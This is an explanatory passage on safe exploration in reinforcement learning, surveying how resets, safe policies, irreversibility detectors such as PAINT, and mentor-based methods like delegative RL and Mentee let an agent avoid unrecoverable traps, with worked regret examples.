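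People can fall into similar "pessimism traps", as philosophers call them, when they follow the example of those before them and choose less ambitious goals. Ravichandran (2026) models these traps in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* and proposes outside financial support that moves a community out of them permanently.

Outside help can also work for the pessimist at the door. Unlike the optimist in the bad room, it can still change its choice, and it would go in if it had reliable evidence that the room was good. But it won't collect that evidence itself, even when doing so takes only one step at the window.

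## Can help, resets or known safe actions restore a guarantee?

Without outside help, an agent loses at least 0.25 per step on average either when the room behind the untried door is good or when it is bad, whatever rule it follows. To improve on this, a designer can give the agent a way to start again, a policy known to be safe, data for learning what it can't undo, or a mentor. A mentor is a person or policy that the agent can ask to choose or show an action.

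### Starting again, or starting from safety

Resets make a permanent loss temporary. *Long-Term Exploration in Persistent MDPs* (2021) uses a stronger version, in which an agent in training can roll back to any state it has visited. The paper tests its algorithm, RbExplore, in the video game Prince of Persia, without rewards or knowledge of the game. At the door, such an agent could look into the room and roll back, losing only a step or two of reward. But rolling back requires a saved copy of the situation, which is possible in a game program but not in the physical world. A person usually has to reset a robot, and a training run of 3 million steps with a reset every 300 steps needs 10,000 resets.

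A known safe policy prevents the loss, but the agent learns nothing from following it. At the door, the agent already has such a policy, which is to take the safe action forever, and it still misses the good room. Methods that start from a safe policy therefore add other kinds of help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes two such methods from work on constrained MDPs, where the agent has to maximise reward while keeping damage within a limit. Both assume that the agent starts with a policy that keeps damage below the limit by some margin, that it observes the damage, and that someone resets it periodically.

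If the safe policy causes less damage than the limit allows, the agent can use the difference to experiment. Suppose the limit is an average damage of 0.1 per episode, the safe policy causes 0.04, and an untried policy could cause up to 1. The agent can use the untried policy in one episode out of 16 and stay within the limit even in the worst case. Without resets, the agent might not recover from the first such experiment.

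An agent can also gradually expand a set of safe states. Cohen and colleagues list methods that allow only actions likely to lead to states similar to those the agent has already observed. Suppose the robot mower can climb slopes of up to 20 degrees, and the slope of the garden changes by at most 5 degrees per metre. Where the mower measures a slope of 10 degrees, everything within 2 metres is safe, so it can drive there and measure again. This keeps it out of the steep ditch, but also off the harmless delivery ramp. If the slope can change by more than 5 degrees per metre, the mower could still drive into the ditch.

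### Can an agent learn which actions are irreversible?

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, looked for signs of irreversibility in the agent's own experience. If two observations always appear in the same order, the agent probably can't get back from the later one to the earlier one. For example, a vase is whole before it is in pieces, never the reverse. The researchers took pairs of observations from the same run, shuffled them, and trained a neural network to predict which came first.

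Suppose the agent takes an action in some state. Let r be the probability that this state appears after the action's outcome, rather than before it, in a run that contains both. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that the agent's current policy returns to the state with probability at most 2r. If r is 0.05, the agent returns at most 10% of the time.

But an agent may fail to return simply because it never tries, so its behaviour must be partly random to show that no policy would return. If it takes every action with a probability above 0.1, then r is at least 0.1³/2 = 0.0005 for any action that some policy can always reverse within three steps. Only an r below 0.0005 rules out such a policy, and the threshold is lower for longer routes back.

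Grinsztajn and colleagues used the estimates to penalize one agent for transitions that seemed irreversible. Another agent used them to reject such actions, sampling again until it found one that seemed reversible enough. In simple test tasks, the team obtained policies that never failed, even without access to the reward. The estimates also made exploration more efficient in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a box pushed into a corner stays there.

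The network needs examples of breakages before it can recognise them. Irreversible changes can also be good. The good room has no exit either, so an agent that rejects all irreversible actions never enters it and loses 0.5 per step. Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out that the method does not have a regret guarantee.

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) lets the agent make irreversible mistakes but trains it to notice them. In one simulated task, a robot can drop a peg off a table, and only outside help can put it back. The method, PAINT, trains a network to recognise states from which the agent can't get back to where it started. It penalises the agent for entering these states and requests a reset when the network's estimated probability that the state is reversible falls below one half.

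At each reset, a person also helps label the states visited since the previous reset as reversible or irreversible. The person only has to label a few of them, because every state before the mistake is reversible and every state after it is irreversible. The person labels the middle state, then the middle of the half that contains the mistake, and so on. For a run of 100,000 steps, 17 labels are enough.

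On two object-moving tasks, PAINT requested 80 and 124 resets, about one for every 25,000 steps, and used about 1,000 and 2,100 labels. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many resets. With a simulated running robot that could flip onto its back, PAINT needed about 750 resets, as many as a version that received a label at every step.

Xie and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss that small errors in the network can cause, but it is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and an error of at most δ in every state, the loss is at most about 20,000δ. No policy can earn a total discounted reward above 100, so the bound is informative only if δ is below 0.005. In a maze test, the network correctly classed the route to the goal as reversible but classed everywhere else as a trap, including places the agent could leave. These errors did no harm because the agent didn't need to visit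 those places.

An agent using PAINT requests help after it makes a mistake, which is acceptable if it dropped a peg but not if it caused an injury. A mentor can step in before the mistake happens.

### A mentor who never enters a trap

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) lets the agent hand over a step to a mentor and watch which action the mentor takes and what follows. In every state, the mentor must avoid all actions that lower the best achievable long-run reward and must take an optimal action with a probability above some small ε, but it can otherwise choose badly.

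Suppose ε is 0.1 and the agent hands control to the mentor at the door. The mentor never enters a bad room, so if it goes in, the room is good. If the mentor has stayed outside for 132 steps, the agent can settle for the safe action, because the mentor would stay outside a good room that long less than once in a million times. Over a million steps, the agent's expected loss is at most about 5 if the room is good and 0 if it is bad. Without a mentor, the expected loss is at least 250,000 in one of the two cases.

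Kosoy's general algorithm starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes the world and the mentor. The agent picks one by Thompson sampling, follows the best policy for it for a while, and draws again. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because the mentor takes only safe actions. Otherwise, the agent lets the mentor act.

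As γ approaches 1, the loss, as a share of the maximum value, shrinks like (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegated steps grows like 1/(1 − γ)^(1/4). An agent that looks 10,000 times further ahead therefore delegates about ten times as many steps. The other factors in the bound are so large that, with ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and the hidden constant set to 1, it guarantees nothing about the loss unless the agent looks at least 28 million steps ahead.

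Maillard and colleagues (2019), in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, study a different kind of help. The learner specifies a policy and requests a rollout, a sample of what happens under that policy. At the door, it could request a rollout of entering. For a large class of multichain MDPs, they prove that a measure they call active regret is of order √T, with only about log T requested transitions. In small grid worlds, their algorithm did better than R-MAX and UCRL. But the bound depends on how bad an irreversible action can be, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell note that both the regret and the number of rollouts grow in proportion to time in the worst case.

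### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's results and those of Maillard and colleagues assume a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time can ask about every one. A self-driving car, however, never meets exactly the same scene twice. Plaut and colleagues therefore allow infinitely many states, in multichain MDPs without resets. At each step the agent can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in that state. The agent never observes its rewards and learns only from these answers.

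Regret here is the mentor's expected total reward over T steps minus the agent's, when both start in the same state and then act separately. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell, regret includes the whole resulting difference in reward. The aim is for both regret and the number of questions to grow more slowly than T.

Access to a mentor is not enough to achieve this. Plaut, Zhu and Russell had proved that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Plaut and colleagues therefore make two further assumptions:

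- What the mentor does in one state is almost as good in a similar state. If the agent copies an action from a state at distance x, the chance of catastrophe rises by at most Lx, for some constant L.
- The mentor follows a fixed rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn, such as "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance". For some classes, including this one, the states must also be random enough that no small set of them comes up too often.

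The distance doesn't have to be physical. Spots of 3.0 and 3.1 mm on an X-ray are usually about equally dangerous, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a suitable distance measure has to place them far apart.

Plaut and colleagues build their algorithm and its proof through three reductions, each of which carries a guarantee from an easier problem over to a harder one:

1. *From constant to occasional feedback.* Some prediction methods learn the mentor's rule with only about log T errors if they see the mentor's choice after every step. The agent instead asks at about k random steps and learns from those alone. Its errors over all T steps are then about T/k times as many as the method would make in k steps.
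2. *From few errors to little harm.* Before it acts on a prediction, the agent checks whether the mentor has already shown the same action in a state within distance ε. If not, it asks. A wrong prediction can therefore raise the chance of catastrophe by at most Lε.
3. *From little harm to high reward.* The algorithm stays the same, and the proof shows that it also earns nearly as much as the mentor.

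Suppose a single number describes each state and T is a million. The algorithm then sets k to about 32,000 and ε to 0.001. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 32 errors, each of which adds at most 0.001L to the chance of catastrophe. The total is at most about 0.032L, and this bound shrinks towards zero as T grows.

### Why does avoiding catastrophe bring reward?

A mower that never leaves its dock avoids the ditch but cuts no grass, so avoiding catastrophe in one particular world doesn't guarantee a high reward. The proof relies on a stronger property of the algorithm, which is that the bound on harm holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies the similarity assumption. It holds this broadly because the agent sees only the mentor's answers and never observes what counts as a catastrophe.

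In the door example, one can define catastrophe as failing to enter the good room. If the mentor would enter, an agent that is safe under every definition of catastrophe must enter too, because staying outside would count as a catastrophe. The same argument applies to any set of states. The agent must be nearly as likely as the mentor to reach that set, so the two end up in similar states.

Plaut and colleagues accordingly divide regret into two parts. The agent can lose reward by being in worse states than the mentor, and this loss is at most T times the total harm. It can also lose reward by acting worse than the mentor would in the same states, which adds at most the total harm. In the example, regret is about 32,000L, or 0.03L per step.

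When n numbers describe each state, regret is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the number of questions grows at the same rate. The table leaves out constants and logarithms:

| Dimension n | Exponent | Average regret after a million steps | Steps until the average falls to 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.03 | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 0.10 | 10⁹ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 0.53 | 10³³ |
| 100 | 201/202 | 0.93 | 10³⁰³ |

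With ten dimensions, the agent also asks for help on about half of the million steps. In the simplest case, the factors missing from the table multiply the regret bound by about 15, giving an average of 0.47 per step for n = 1 and 7.9 for n = 10. Since rewards are at most 1 per step, the bound for ten dimensions provides no guarantee.

The exponent is poor because the agent needs examples from every part of the space. Dividing each dimension into five parts gives five regions in one dimension but almost 10 million in ten. Plaut and colleagues note that a 2012 theorem by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent for problems in which the agent can recover from every mistake, so traps are not the cause. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a set of earlier examples could replace many of the questions.

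### Asking when there is something to learn

Cohen and colleagues proved that agents that try everything end up destroyed or incapacitated. They also designed an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee assigns probabilities to possible worlds and to possible mentor policies. It calculates how much information it can expect to gain if the mentor acts for one step, two steps and so on, and it is more likely to hand control to the mentor when the expected gain is larger. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

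The questions become rarer because the agent has only a finite amount to learn. If ten hypotheses are equally likely, finding the true one takes about 3.3 bits of information, so the agent can expect at most 33 steps on which the mentor's action provides at least 0.1 bit. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of handing over to the mentor falls to zero and that Mentee does at least as well as its mentor in the limit. This holds in every computable environment, as long as there is a fixed bound on how far ahead the agent effectively looks.

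They tested an approximate version in the grid world where Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling fell into traps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than the mentor and the other three agents, and it handed control to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. It outperformed the mentor because it could return to sources of reward. The test was small, and few real mentors know where every trap is.

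Mentee is as safe as its mentor only when it explores. When it acts for itself to pursue reward, it can still generalise wrongly and walk into a trap. Alternatively, the agent could explore while the mentor blocks dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this better if the mentor can recognise danger in time. But a mentor may never take some dangerous sequence of actions simply because the sequence is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger when an agent begins it.

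### What if the mentor is wrong, or the agent misses something new?

Plaut and colleagues' guarantee compares the agent only with its mentor. If the mentor stays outside a good room, the agent does too, and it has zero regret even though it earns 0.5 less per step than the best policy. If the mentor walks into a bad room, an agent that follows also has zero regret.

Kosoy's agent can overcome a timid mentor, as in the example with ε = 0.1, but a careless mentor is more dangerous because the agent's safety check accepts any action the mentor might take. If the mentor accidentally enters a trap once in 10,000 steps, the check accepts that action too, and the agent may choose it deliberately.

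A different problem arises when the mentor is inconsistent. For example, two doctors might take turns as mentor and treat identical patients differently, so that no single rule in the class matches all their answers. The standard bound on prediction losses then grows like √T instead of log T, which Plaut and colleagues say is too weak for their last reduction to guarantee that regret grows more slowly than time.

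Their agent also has to measure the distance between states perfectly, which amounts to noticing every unfamiliar situation. They acknowledge this is a major open problem. Suppose a car judges similarity by its camera image, and black ice looks like wet asphalt. The car finds a close match among its earlier examples and keeps its speed without asking for help. Only one of its random questions could reveal the error, and it asks those on about 3% of steps in the million-step example. PAINT has a similar weakness. If irreversible states first appear late in training, its network may misclassify them as reversible and delay the call for help.

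A mentor may also be unavailable. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn caution from bad experiences it survives, as a person does after food poisoning. Their agent can't do this because it doesn't learn from the rewards it receives.
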